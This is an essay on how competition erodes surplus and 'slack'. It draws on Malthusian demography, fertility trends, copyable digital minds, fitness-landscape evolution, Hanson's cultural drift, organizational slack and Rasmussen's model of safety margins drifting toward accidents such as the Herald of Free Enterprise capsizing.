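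If competitors ran as software, several of the present obstacles to selection would disappear. Programs can be copied exactly, so their advantages would pass on in full. In a population of ten billion programs with equal chances of being copied, the drift threshold would fall to 1 in 20 billion. Dutta and Radner find that their result still holds if rivals can copy the best firm after a delay, but fails if they can copy it instantly and without limit, because no investor would then put money into anything else. Software can be copied almost that freely, unlike a factory or an experienced manager. If employers could duplicate workers at will, workers would also be as abundant as the iron law of wages requires.

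Exact copying might weaken selection in one respect, because selection acts on differences and ten billion identical programs have none. Competition would then be between a few designs and their owners, where luck and market power may matter more.

Imperfect competition belongs beside Alexander's four brakes, since it slows destructive competition and probably explains much of why firms and people can now keep unprofitable habits. It is closest to the three he calls bad reasons. Nobody made prices hard to compare or know-how hard to copy in order to protect human values, and these obstacles protect a car dealer's tricks just as they protect a farmer's fondness for plum tomatoes. Imperfect competition also depends partly on the first brake, surplus. A productive plant can treat its workers well because it has a surplus, and imperfect competition explains only why its rivals have not yet taken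 that surplus away.

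## Excess resources and the return of scarcity

Alexander illustrates the first brake, excess resources, with a dead whale. Little food reaches the deep sea, and the animals there live mostly by eating or parasitizing one another. Occasionally a whale's carcass sinks to the bottom, and the few animals that find it have more food than they can eat. Then others arrive, the fastest breeders multiply, and the meat runs out. Alexander thinks people today are living in a similar period of temporary abundance.

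Unlike a carcass, which can only shrink, the human surplus has been growing for about two centuries. Robin Hanson argues in *This is the Dream Time* (2009) that this growth has to end. Suppose income doubles only once a century, far more slowly than now. Over a million years it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000. Our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to yield about 10^2930 times the whole world's present income. Even after about 23,000 years, each atom would have to yield the whole world's present income. Better designs can make the same atoms more valuable, but hardly by that much.

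This shows that income cannot grow forever, but a rich population that stopped growing could stay rich. To conclude that people will end up poor, Hanson also has to assume that they remain free to have as many children as they like. Groups that want large families would then grow faster than the economy until income per person fell to near subsistence, unless "strong central controls" prevented it. A reader replied that this freedom is unlikely to be universal, because whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction where it causes problems. The reader expected some crowded, poor regions in a universe that otherwise looks much like today's world. That outcome is possible only if the other regions can keep the crowded ones from spreading into them.

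Hanson takes the name "dream time" from Aboriginal Australian belief and does not mean it as praise. He argues that wealth softens the consequences of people's mistakes, so they can live long and happily while holding wild beliefs and having far fewer children than they could afford. He later developed this concern into a theory of cultural drift. Alexander keeps the name but sees the period as a refuge, because most of what he wants to save is behaviour that does not help people compete.

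### The Malthusian model

In Malthus's theory, higher income lets people raise more children or keeps more of them alive, so the population grows. More people then work the same land, each extra worker adds less to the harvest, and income falls until births only just replace deaths. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, gives the usual equations. Without the random shocks, they are:

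- wage: w = α − βp
- birth rate: b = c₁ + γw
- death rate: d = c₂ − δw
- next year's population: p + b − d

Here w and p are the logarithms of the real wage and of population, and α is the level of technology. The other Greek letters measure responses: β is how much crowding lowers wages, γ is how much higher wages raise births, and δ is how much they reduce deaths. The population stops changing when births equal deaths, which happens at the wage

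w* = (c₂ − c₁) / (γ + δ)

This formula does not include technology, so a better plough raises wages only until the population grows enough to bring them back to w*. If β is 0.5, an invention that initially raises wages by 10% eventually makes the population 21% larger at the old wage. A custom of marrying later, which lowers c₁, and a new deadly disease, which raises c₂, both make people permanently richer.

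The return to w* can be slow. If a 10% rise in wages adds 0.2 percentage points to yearly population growth, half of any wage gain remains after about 66 years.

Ashraf and Galor tested the prediction about technology by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They measured technology by how long ago each region had taken up farming, since an early start gave people longer to improve their methods. They also measured the land's natural productivity. Regions with an early start or better land had much denser populations by 1500, but not significantly higher incomes per person. Income estimates that far back are rough and cover fewer countries than population estimates do, so Ashraf and Galor could have missed a modest effect on income.

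*On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), a blog post by a historian of Rome, accepts Malthus's logic but argues that it has seldom had enough time to play out. Farming populations grew slowly, and an invasion, a plague or a new technique often arrived before they reached the limit of their land. World population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, which suggests that this limit kept rising. A better-run society could therefore keep some of its gains for centuries. This fits the slow return of scarcity in the equations, and suggests that the Malthusian condition describes a pull on living standards better than it describes how most generations lived.

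A surplus can also end suddenly. *The Invisible Cliff* (Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder, 2014) models farmers who settle new land. At first they produce more food than they need, and their birth and death rates stay constant, so they cannot foresee a shortage from those rates. Then, in a brief transition, food shortages raise the death rate and lower the birth rate, and a Malthusian phase of indefinite length begins. A larger habitat or a better yield prolongs the surplus, while a larger founding group or higher fertility shortens it. Because the population grows exponentially during the surplus, twice as much land allows only about one more doubling of the population before the shortages begin.

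### The demographic transition

Malthus's forecast failed because the economy grew faster than he expected and population grew more slowly, as Bostrom explains in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). When Bostrom wrote, the world economy had grown by about 3% a year for three decades, while population was growing by just over 1%. At those rates, income per person doubles about every 35 years.

Population growth slowed because of the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates follow. Malthus wrote during the early stage in Britain, when death rates had begun to fall but birth rates had not, and he mistook that unusually rapid growth for normal. In the model, γ later became negative because richer people had fewer children. Once that effect outweighs δ, a wage above w* shrinks the population, which raises the wage further.

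Higher income may not be the main cause of falling fertility. *A Cohort Perspective on Latin America's Fertility Transition* uses census records from 17 countries to follow women born between the 1920s and the 1970s. Within each region, the number of children women bore fell one for one with the decline in mortality. Among the social changes, women's education and the move out of farming were the best predictors of smaller families. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* finds that short-term changes in income or prices cannot explain the decline there, and points to a broad change in what adults want from life, in which parenthood matters less. People have been spending much of their surplus on things other than descendants, which is the behaviour Hanson expects selection to remove.

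Low fertility has become very common. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reports that the worldwide average number of births per woman has fallen from about 5 in 1950 to a little above 2 today. Two-thirds of people live in countries where the figure is below 2. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), a blog post on the article, gives an average of 1.5 for the 115 richest countries. At that rate, each generation is three-quarters the size of the one before, a fall of 44% over two generations. According to an earlier chapter by Geruso and Spears (2023), population scientists expect the world's population to start shrinking within the lifetimes of children born today.

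Yearly birth rates can mislead, because they fall when women postpone having children and recover when those children arrive. Geruso and Spears therefore also count how many children women have had by the end of their childbearing years. By that measure, fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 24 of the countries with good records, and no later generation of women in any of them has returned to 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population constant. When Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost unobtainable, the yearly birth rate jumped for a while, but the number of children women had over their lives did not change.

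### Whether large families will restore scarcity

An average can hide a small group that is growing fast. Alexander, following Bostrom, discusses the Quiverfull movement, a group of Christians who believe God wants them to have as many children as possible. Its supporters have calculated in articles that if they start as 2% of the population and have eight children per couple while everyone else has two, they will be half the population within three generations.

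The calculation is right if every child stays. But the same supporters admit that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults, though they hope to keep more of their own. The table shows their example at different retention rates, assuming that those who leave have two children per couple and nobody joins from outside.

| Children who stay in the movement | Staying children per couple | Share of population after three generations |
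|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 57% |
| 50% | 4 | 11% |
| 25% | 2 | 1.7% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.9% |

With eight children per couple, the movement grows only if it keeps more than a quarter of them. Alexander comments that the believers have more children than other people, who are winning those children over. Some groups do keep enough. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and has grown despite many defections. Hutterite women have had nine children on average.

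The tendency to have large families may also be inherited genetically. Studies of twins and other relatives in modern societies attribute roughly 20 to 40% of the variation in family size to genes. Children also come disproportionately from large families. If half of all couples have four children and half have none, the average couple has two, but every child grows up in a family with four children. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) uses a heritability of 30% to replace the United Nations' assumption that fertility in countries past the demographic transition settles around a long-term average. In its model, each generation's fertility moves 30% of the way from the number of children the average couple has towards the number in the family the average child grew up in.

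Their median projection for world fertility in 2100 is 2.21 children per woman, compared with 1.82 in the standard model. They project a median world population of 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion, and Europe's fertility reaches 2.46 instead of 1.83.

In the equation behind these figures, Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which the average child's family is always one child larger than the average couple's. Fertility after the transition therefore rises without limit by 0.3 children per thirty-year generation, whatever its level, and would go from 1.5 to 2.1 in sixty years. In the rich countries, which finished the transition long ago, lifetime fertility has mostly fallen. Collins and Oliver Richards had already predicted a lasting recovery in a working paper, reported in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*, based on a rise in developed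 countries that did not last. The demographers Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois, in a commentary summarized by their institute, IIASA, say that the data do not support the idea of a rebound.

Selection could still be raising fertility even if culture is lowering it by more. Collins and Page acknowledge that cultural or environmental change could make fertility rise faster or slower than they project. In *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, Vogl used data from 40 developing countries and found that the link between mothers' and daughters' fertility breaks down when fertility starts to fall, then strengthens again as the transition proceeds. Selection may therefore have a stronger effect later than it has had so far.

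Even a strong link between mothers' and daughters' fertility does not guarantee that a group will grow. If a group has 2.6 children per couple and keeps 70% of them, only 1.82 stay, and the group shrinks unless enough outsiders join. Its share of the population may still rise if everyone else is shrinking faster. A group's high fertility also does not stay fixed. In surveys of 48 mostly developing countries, the number of children women had by age 30 fell from one generation to the next in all but two. In the United States, lifetime fertility fell by about a fifth between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, among both religious and non-religious women.

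The newest model on the other side is in *Composition Beats Collapse* (Galiani and Sosa, 2025). In it, parents try to pass on their identity, and groups that combine high fertility with high retention eventually make the whole population grow. Over ten generations, Muslims become the world's largest religious tradition. The shift in composition is believable, but the return to growth is less so. The projected US population grows when Galiani and Sosa divide Americans by religion but shrinks when they divide them by race. This is partly because they used lifetime births, which reflect the higher fertility of past decades, for the religious groups and 2023 birth rates for the racial groups.

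In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson names his colleague Bryan Caplan among the many who are confident that selection will soon end the decline. Nothing so far justifies expecting this soon. The argument that selection will end the decline in the long run is harder to dismiss, since selection favours groups that retain their children as members as well as groups that have many children. Bostrom writes that if present conditions stayed the same, people would evolve a desire for big families or an aversion to contraceptives, and Malthus would eventually be right. But conditions have changed in every recent generation, and selection on human families takes many generations.

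### Minds that can be copied

Alexander calls the idea of a population explosion through biological or cultural evolution "a philosophical toy at best", but thinks technology makes one plausible. A woman can have only about one baby every nine months, and each child needs some eighteen years of care, while software minds would face neither delay.

Suppose a society has a thousand times what its members need to live. Its population can double about ten times before the surplus is gone, because 2^10 is 1,024. That takes 250 years at 25 years per doubling, or ten days at one day per doubling. Hanson guesses that an economy of emulated people might double every month, but if their population doubled every day, that growth would make the surplus last only about eight hours longer. For comparison, the human population grew from about 4 million hunter-gatherers to more than 6 billion when Bostrom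 wrote, which is between ten and eleven doublings over roughly ten thousand years.

The ten-day figure assumes that enough computers are already built and idle. Each copy needs a machine to run on, with power and cooling. If factories must first make the machines, the population can grow no faster than the number of machines, and ten doublings at Hanson's monthly rate would take ten months. That is still very fast, but it requires an economy that doubles every month, and no economy has come close to that rate.

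However, wages could fall before the computers run out. As long as a digital worker earns more than it costs to rent a computer, somebody can profit by running another copy. The copies compete for jobs and computers until their pay barely covers the rent. The surplus still exists, but it goes to whoever owns the computers.

Those owners need not spend it on more copies. One might keep half of its machines for art, or run a few minds in great comfort. Suppose an art lover spends a tenth of its returns this way, while a rival reinvests everything and doubles its wealth each month. If the art lover grows nine-tenths as fast, then after ten months the rival has 1,024 times its original wealth and the art lover has 512 times, so the art lover has fallen behind but is still much richer than before. The art can continue if property is secure. It is in danger if the rival can take the machines by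 force, or if both must keep bidding for something in fixed supply, such as land or energy.

Unrestricted copying is the assumption that matters most. Bostrom says that digital minds could quickly bring about a Malthusian condition "unless reproduction were limited". A law could cap the number of copies, the owner of a mind's files could refuse to release them, or the minds might not want to multiply. But Alexander argues that unless everyone can agree on a ban, those who copy will outcompete those who don't. A limit would indeed work only if there were very few exceptions. In a population of a billion, a single mind that ignored the limit and doubled every day would outnumber all the others in thirty days if it could get enough computers.

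That condition makes enforcement easier, because a billion computers are much harder to hide than a file, but someone still has to do the enforcing. The human surplus has lasted without a worldwide limit on births because most couples chose small families. If anyone could copy minds, a surplus among those minds would last only as long as coordination, the fourth brake, limited the copying.

### Life near subsistence

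Hanson expects his distant descendants to live near subsistence and still be "basically happy". Subsistence means only that income just covers what people need to survive and maintain their numbers, so lives at subsistence can differ in how pleasant they are. *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* makes a similar point about the past. A peasant may eat 3,000 calories a day in a mud hut with no pottery, or eat the same amount under a tiled roof with good dishes and clean water from an aqueduct. A simple Malthusian analysis treats these lives as equal. The better life is possible because a society with more people can spare more of them from farming to make pots and build aqueducts.

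In Hanson's picture of emulated people, wages barely pay for the hardware they run on, and most of them work at least half their waking hours. But they live in beautiful virtual cities, without hunger, cold or disease. Most are copies of about a thousand people who were exceptionally good at their work, and they love their jobs.

This is a better answer to the claim that a crowded future must be miserable than to Alexander's fear that competitors will remove whatever slows them down. Some pleasures would be safe because they cost almost nothing, and a worker that enjoys its job may well do it better. Other pleasures take time, and time on a computer costs money. A digital worker could have a magnificent view for almost nothing, but spending an afternoon looking at it would cost an afternoon's computer rental.

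## What evolves when competition slackens

A surplus protects art only if nobody has to spend it on keeping up with rivals. Art needs slack, or enough freedom from immediate competitive pressure that a habit that puts someone at a disadvantage does not bring instant defeat. Mowshowitz, from whom Alexander takes the term, defines slack as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. A person with slack can turn down a bad job, plan years ahead or do something just for fun. Surplus and slack usually go together, but not always. A firm with money in the bank has little slack if a price war forces it to spend everything on keeping its customers. A car maker that loses money may have plenty of slack if a tariff keeps foreign rivals out.

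Slack might do no more than keep costly traits alive for a while. It could also let evolution find traits that constant competition would never reach, or let useful traits decay because nothing removes the faulty copies. There is some evidence for each of these effects.

### An eye in three parts

In *Studies On Slack* (2020), Alexander argues that very intense competition is bad even at producing good competitors. He imagines a planet of eyeless animals that could evolve an eye only in three successive parts, each requiring its own rare mutations. An animal with all three parts would outcompete all the others. But each part increases the amount of food an animal needs by 1%, and one or two parts alone are useless.

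If the fittest animal always wins, an animal with only the first part of an eye always loses to its eyeless neighbours, and the eye never evolves. If luck matters more, its descendants may last long enough to acquire the second part and then the third. Alexander suggests that this luck could come from a disaster that empties the land, giving the survivors' descendants dozens of generations of plenty, or from a gene taking over by chance in an isolated valley. With no competition at all, a few animals might develop eyes by chance, but the eyes would not spread. He concludes that evolution works best between these two extremes.

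Alexander acknowledges that eyes on Earth did not evolve this way, because each stage was useful. The biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated in 1994 that a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could become an eye with a lens in under 400,000 generations, through small changes that each improved vision. Slack matters for improvements whose early stages are a disadvantage.

Alexander thinks research is often like that. Suppose a university reviews its researchers every year. One has published five fashionable papers, and another is halfway through the first stage of a three-stage project that might lead to a great discovery. The second researcher loses their job. In *Survival of the sloppiest*, Cutts (2026) interviews Paul Smaldino, who studies a related process. Doctoral students learn methods from their supervisors and then use them to compete for jobs, so if the job market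 rewards the wrong things, bad methods can spread even if nobody is trying to cheat. In *The sterile society*, Tan (2026) argues more generally that intense competition over a convenient proxy removes the variety needed for long-term adaptation, though the article is a perspective piece and doesn't test the idea.

Alexander's most hopeful example is Toyota. As he tells it, Japan's high tariffs after the Second World War gave its car makers time to develop their own methods while they were still worse than their American rivals. American tariffs were low enough that Toyota could later win customers in the United States, and American firms then had to copy it. He invites correction on the history, but if he is right, Toyota needed protection first and competition later.

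### Crossing a valley

Biologists describe the eye problem with a fitness landscape, a map on which each location is a possible set of genes and its height is their fitness. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* defines a local peak as a set of genes that any single mutation would make less fit. A valley is a stretch where each step lowers fitness, even if a higher peak lies beyond it. Selection pushes a population uphill, so strong selection can hold it on a low peak forever.

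The geneticist Sewall Wright, who introduced this picture in the 1930s, also proposed a way across, which he called the shifting balance. A species lives in many small groups that exchange few migrants. Chance carries one group down into a valley, and selection takes it up a higher peak on the other side. The group then thrives and sends out migrants, who spread its genes to the rest of the species.

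In the best-known criticism of Wright's theory, from 1997, Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli accepted that chance can move a group between peaks. But they argued that a population can often change peaks without such luck, and that the new genes would have trouble spreading to other groups. Parts of a complex adaptation that evolved in different groups would also be hard to bring together. They found few cases in nature that the theory explained better than ordinary selection in a large population did.

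Bitbol and Schwab (2013), in *Quantifying the role of population subdivision in evolution on rugged fitness landscapes*, examined the effect of subdivision alone. In their model, groups of equal size exchange a few members at random. One mutation is harmful or neutral, and a second, added to the first, is beneficial. In a small group, the first mutation can spread to every member by chance, and the second can then arise in any of them. In a large population this almost never happens, so the second mutation must occur in one of the few carriers of the first before selection removes them.

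Suppose that the first mutation reduces fitness by 1%, that both together increase it by 10%, and that each occurs once in a million births. By Bitbol and Schwab's formulas, ten groups of 160 would at best cross this fitness valley about 200 times as fast as a single population of 1,600. Dividing the population would not help if each group had more than about 700 members, because selection within each group would be too effective against the first mutation. Migration also has to be rare enough for the groups to evolve separately, yet common enough for the successful pair of mutations to spread.

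### Experiments with divided populations

In a 2015 study, Joshua Nahum and his colleagues tested the idea with the gut bacterium *E. coli*. They divided each population into a grid of 96 subpopulations. In some populations, bacteria could migrate only between neighbouring subpopulations, and in others they could migrate between any two. The populations with restricted migration adapted more slowly at first but ended up fitter. In computer simulations of a landscape with a single peak, restricted migration only slowed adaptation, so the result suggests that the bacteria faced a landscape with several peaks.

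This is good evidence that dividing competitors can help, but weaker evidence for slack in the ordinary sense, because competition inside each of the 96 subpopulations was as fierce as ever. The bacteria were sheltered only from winners in distant subpopulations, much as Toyota was sheltered from Detroit's carmakers.

*Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes* (2008) compared 24 small populations of *E. coli* with six populations about fifty times as large over 500 generations. In a simple glucose medium, the small populations adapted less well than the large ones. In a rich broth with many nutrients, the small populations varied more, and some became fitter than the large ones. Being small thus gives a population a chance of ending up fitter, but also a risk of ending up less fit.

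Other evidence favours large populations. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* modelled evolution on eight experimentally measured landscapes. Larger populations generally climbed higher early on, and only two landscapes had a notable optimum at an intermediate size. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with twelve large populations of *E. coli*, fitness has kept rising for tens of thousands of generations without any deliberate slack. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, however, reports one population that seems stuck. It was the least fit of those without an unusually high mutation rate, so it had the most room to improve, but it improved less than any other between generations 40,000 and 60,000.

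Among people, unlike among bacteria, the benefits of slack also depend on motives. A reader of *Studies On Slack* pointed out that a selfish scientist with a secure job will play video games, and a selfish monopolist will buy a yacht. Only those who already want to do good research will use the freedom for it. This seems right, and it means that slack among people works mostly through their values, whereas in the eye example it works through chance.

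The eye example is a limited guide to what slack can do for art. A half-evolved eye is worth protecting because the finished eye gives an animal a competitive advantage. Art may never give rats such an advantage, and if it doesn't, slack can only delay its disappearance.

### Traits that nothing maintains

The case against slack is that useful traits need selection to maintain them. Mutations damage genes at random, and when a trait no longer affects survival, animals with a damaged version leave as many young as the rest. Biologists call this relaxed selection. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, for example, but the ancestors of monkeys, apes and humans got enough from their food and lost the working version of a gene needed to make the vitamin tens of millions of years ago. The loss did little harm until sailors spent months without fresh food and got scurvy.

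Slack does not explain every lost trait. Mexican cavefish have lost their eyes, which are useless in the dark, but in 2015 Damian Moran and colleagues estimated that vision would use 5 to 15% of a resting fish's energy, depending on its size. Where food is scarce, selection would strongly favor saving that energy by losing the eyes. Eyes might have lasted longer in a cave with more food.

Lenski's bacteria show how hard it can be to tell these causes apart. They live on glucose and don't need their ability to digest other foods. In 2000 Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported that much of this ability had decayed after 20,000 generations. They thought the main cause was that mutations that helped on glucose harmed other abilities. In 2014 Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx measured growth directly after 50,000 generations. They found fewer losses, mostly in populations with high mutation rates,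 which suggests that random damage had gradually built up. Unused abilities therefore decay, but slowly if DNA is copied accurately.

### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson thinks something similar is happening to human culture. In a 2025 interview for The Generalist's *Modern Meditations*, he argues that culture made people hard-working and attentive to the future because cultures with such habits outlasted the others. This process needs many different cultures, strong selection among them and little undirected change within each. In the 1700s there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war and famine destroyed those that did badly. Hanson says there is now nearly a single world culture, which is rich enough to survive its mistakes and whose members admire people who change it.

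*Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes passages in which Hanson says that technology and business practices still evolve well, because individuals can vary them and others can copy what works. He worries about shared norms, such as those on marriage and parenting, which one person can hardly change alone. He uses "drift" more loosely than biologists do, to include changes that activists pursue on purpose, as long as adaptive pressure does not guide them.

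Hanson's main example is low fertility. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate* (2026) reports on an analysis which found that humanity is probably, for the first time, having too few children to replace itself. Hanson expects population to shrink and innovation to stop within about 50 to 100 years, after which groups such as the Amish would take centuries to build a new civilization. In an October 2026 post, Hanson (2026) warns that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless people find some way to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

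*Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for low fertility, arguing that modern life has made it cheap to have no children and more expensive to have a third. On this view, couples are responding sensibly to what children cost them. Hanson could accept this and still say that a well-adapted culture would have found norms to offset the cost. But if this explanation is right, low fertility alone is not evidence that norms are changing at random.

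The forecast about innovation is also doubtful. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* notes that the economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialized institutions have made progress less dependent on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He grants that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but doubts that it will arrive in time. That doubt is harder to defend now that AI is proving famous mathematical conjectures.

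### Maladaptive and bad

Even if Hanson is right about the facts, "maladaptive" means only that a practice reduces the chances that a culture or family line will last, not that it makes anyone's life worse. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* points out that people regularly give up some genetic fitness for other things they value. A couple who have one child and spend their evenings playing music may have done very well by their own standards despite their low genetic fitness.

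*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* argues that if the Amish replace today's liberal culture, selection among cultures is working as it should, and that the result is bad only to people who value what would disappear, such as liberal norms and rapid innovation. Hanson agreed in his reply. He compared the replacement to the fall of Rome, which people who loved Roman culture should have wanted to prevent, and added that the fall of a global culture would probably be widely destructive.

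That reply brings Hanson close to Alexander, since both want to keep things that competition may not reward. Hanson thinks a culture has to become more adaptive to survive, and he has a point, since a culture without members has no one to enjoy its music. But some ways of becoming more adaptive would sacrifice what he wants to save. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes this circular problem and acknowledges that it does not fully resolve it.

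### How long slack can preserve a value

Slack makes a disadvantageous value last longer, but the disadvantage remains. If making art puts rats at a 1% disadvantage in every generation, the share of rats that make art falls from half to 1% in about 457 generations. If the disadvantage applies in only one generation out of ten, the fall takes about 4,570 generations. For humans, that would be more than 100,000 years, longer than any surplus has lasted so far.

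A custom that puts its followers at no competitive disadvantage may still disappear much sooner if people copy it badly. Suppose one in twenty children raised with the custom fails to learn it in each generation, and no one else adopts it. Its share of the population halves in about fourteen generations, or 350 years, even without competition. Slack gives people time to teach the custom, but they will only do so if they want to.

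People who want to preserve a practice can organize to pass it on. If a culture that values truth is at risk of being lost, *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests building monasteries, as people have done before, which would be easier than repairing cultural evolution everywhere. A monastery can keep a practice alive through several poor centuries if it keeps recruiting monks and holds on to its land.

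## Organizational slack and the erosion of safety margins

Companies also have practices they could sacrifice for an advantage, including precautions against accidents. Whether they keep these precautions may depend on organizational slack, the money, staff, time or capacity an organization holds beyond what its current output requires. For example, a ferry company might have an officer free to check the doors before sailing, or a chemical plant might have a spare pump. These safeguards cost money every day, but the accidents they prevent are rare, so a rival without them may look better run for years. If Alexander is right, competition should gradually eliminate these safeguards.

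### What spare resources do for an organization

Richard Cyert and James March gave organizational slack its standard definition in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They saw a firm as a coalition of owners, managers, workers and others, each of whom will leave if the firm offers too little. Slack is the difference between the firm's resources and what it must pay to keep every member. If a firm takes in $100 million and could keep everyone for $92 million, it has $8 million of slack, which it may spend on higher wages, bigger dividends or nicer offices than it needs.

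Slack absorbs shocks because the firm can cut this extra spending in a bad year before anyone leaves. It also settles conflicts, because managers who can fund two rival departments don't have to decide which one is right. And it pays for experiments that nobody could justify by their expected returns. Bourgeois, who reviewed these ideas in 1981, noted that slack also reduces the information an organization must process. For example, two workshops with a large stock of parts between them don't need to coordinate their schedules. He complained that writers on slack seldom tried to measure it, and proposed several measures, including one based on company accounts.

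Researchers often distinguish three types of slack, as Carnes, Xu and colleagues explain in *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship* (2019). Available slack, such as cash, is the easiest to use. Recoverable slack is tied up in overheads, but the firm can get it back with some effort. Potential slack is the firm's unused capacity to borrow.

Many economists regard slack as waste. In 1966 Harvey Leibenstein introduced the term "X-inefficiency" for the gap between what a firm produces and what it could produce from the same inputs, and he thought weak competition was one cause. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than their profitable projects need tend to spend it badly instead of returning it to shareholders. One of his examples was the oil company Mobil, which had bought the owner of a department store chain. Jensen recommended debt,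 because a firm that owes interest has less cash to waste. On this view, owners and customers benefit when competition removes slack.

### Measuring the benefits

Each side may be right at a different level of slack. In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) studied 264 departments of two multinational corporations. They asked managers how much their department's output would suffer if everyone spent 10% of their time on unrelated work, or if the department's budget were cut by 10%. Departments whose managers expected little harm counted as having a lot of slack. Innovation was highest in departments with a moderate amount. Their explanation is that slack encourages experiments but weakens the discipline that stops bad ones.

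These two effects can produce a peak, as an invented example shows. Suppose a department with a fraction x of its resources to spare starts 100x projects, and a fraction 1 − 2x of them succeed. It gets 8 successful projects with 10% slack, 12.5 with 25%, and 8 again with 40%.

Firms with more slack also tend to perform better financially. In *Slack Resources and Firm Performance*, Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues (2004) combined 80 samples from 66 studies, with a total sample size of 54,249, and found that available, recoverable and potential slack were all positively related to performance. But successful firms also accumulate cash, so success may cause slack. If slack caused the better performance, earlier slack might predict performance better than current slack does. Daniel and colleagues expected this but did not find it for recoverable or potential slack.

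Published results may also be too favourable. Harrison, Banks and colleagues (2017), in *Publication Bias in Strategic Management Research*, checked 65 sets of published results on what predicts firm performance. Their corrections for missing studies changed the correlations by 0.05 on average, and by as much as 0.19. A correction of 0.05 would matter a good deal if the correlation between slack and performance is small.

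The effect of slack on performance depends on its type and amount. Vanacker, Collewaert and Zahra, in *Slack Resources, Firm Performance and the Institutional Context*, followed 162,633 private firms in 26 European countries. Financial slack improved the firms' performance, though each addition helped less than the last, while spare staff reduced it. *Organizational slack*, a study of 529 high-tech companies in Taiwan, found that firms with either a little slack or a lot did better than those in between.

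The result on staff is worrying for safety. *In praise of slack* (2001) defends having time and people that managers do not constantly measure against short-term efficiency, and careful checking depends on both. If spare staff lower profits, a competitive market will tend to remove the slack that safety needs most. But slack does not always make an organization safer. *The silence of the slacked* (2025) argues that the slack that protects a firm from outside shocks can also obscure signals the firm should notice.

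### Rasmussen's model of drift toward accidents

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how an organization can use up its safety margin without anyone deciding to. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) represents the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the work costs so much that the business fails; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

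People have a good deal of freedom inside this space because no set of instructions covers every situation. Rasmussen points out that civil servants can go on strike just by following all their rules. People try small variations in how they work, which he compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Managers press for cheaper methods, and workers find easier ones. Both push the work away from the boundaries of cost and workload, and so toward the boundary of safety.

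People feel high costs and hard work immediately, but they may get no warning that an accident is close. A dangerous process usually has several defences so that one failure does no harm, which also means that nobody notices when one lapses. Suppose a process has four independent defences that each fail once in 100 operations, and an accident happens only if all four fail together. At a thousand operations a year, the expected rate is one accident every 100,000 years. It rises to one every 1,000 years if one defence lapses, one every ten years if two lapse, and ten a year if three lapse.

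| Defences still in use | Chance of an accident per operation | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | one in 100,000 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | one in 1,000 years |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | one in 10 years |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | ten a year |

A firm could drop two of its four defences to save money and quite probably have no accident for years. The people responsible for the defences may also work in separate departments, each relying on precautions that another has already dropped. In Rasmussen's view, such a system is already set up for an accident, which an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour can trigger. If that slip had not happened, another would probably have caused the accident later.

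Rasmussen thinks safety campaigns help only while they continue, because they push against pressures that never stop. Wider safety margins may not last either, since people adapt to them, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. He puts more hope in showing people where the boundary of safe operation is and letting them practise near it.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen's theory into a computer simulation and reproduced the drift. The pressures he describes are therefore enough to produce it in principle, but the simulation doesn't show how often they do so in practice or that they come from competition.

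### The Herald of Free Enterprise

One of Rasmussen's main examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing 193 people. It had sailed with its bow doors open. As it picked up speed, water flooded the vehicle deck, and the ship rolled over within minutes. The judge Barry Sheen led the official investigation, which reported later that year.

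The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer was supposed to make sure they were closed, but he also had to be on the bridge for departure, and officers had come to think that seeing somebody at the controls was enough. The captain could not see the doors, and the company's standing orders let him assume the ship was ready for sea if nobody reported a problem.

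Some of the pressure came from the schedule. In 1986 the company's operations manager at Zeebrugge told staff in a memo that "sailing late out of Zeebrugge isn't on" and that he wanted ships to leave 15 minutes early. The ferry also carried fewer deck officers on this route than on the shorter one to Calais. The ramp at Zeebrugge could not always reach the upper vehicle deck, so the crew filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. The ship sailed before the pumps had emptied them. A faster pump would have cost £25,000, which the company considered too much.

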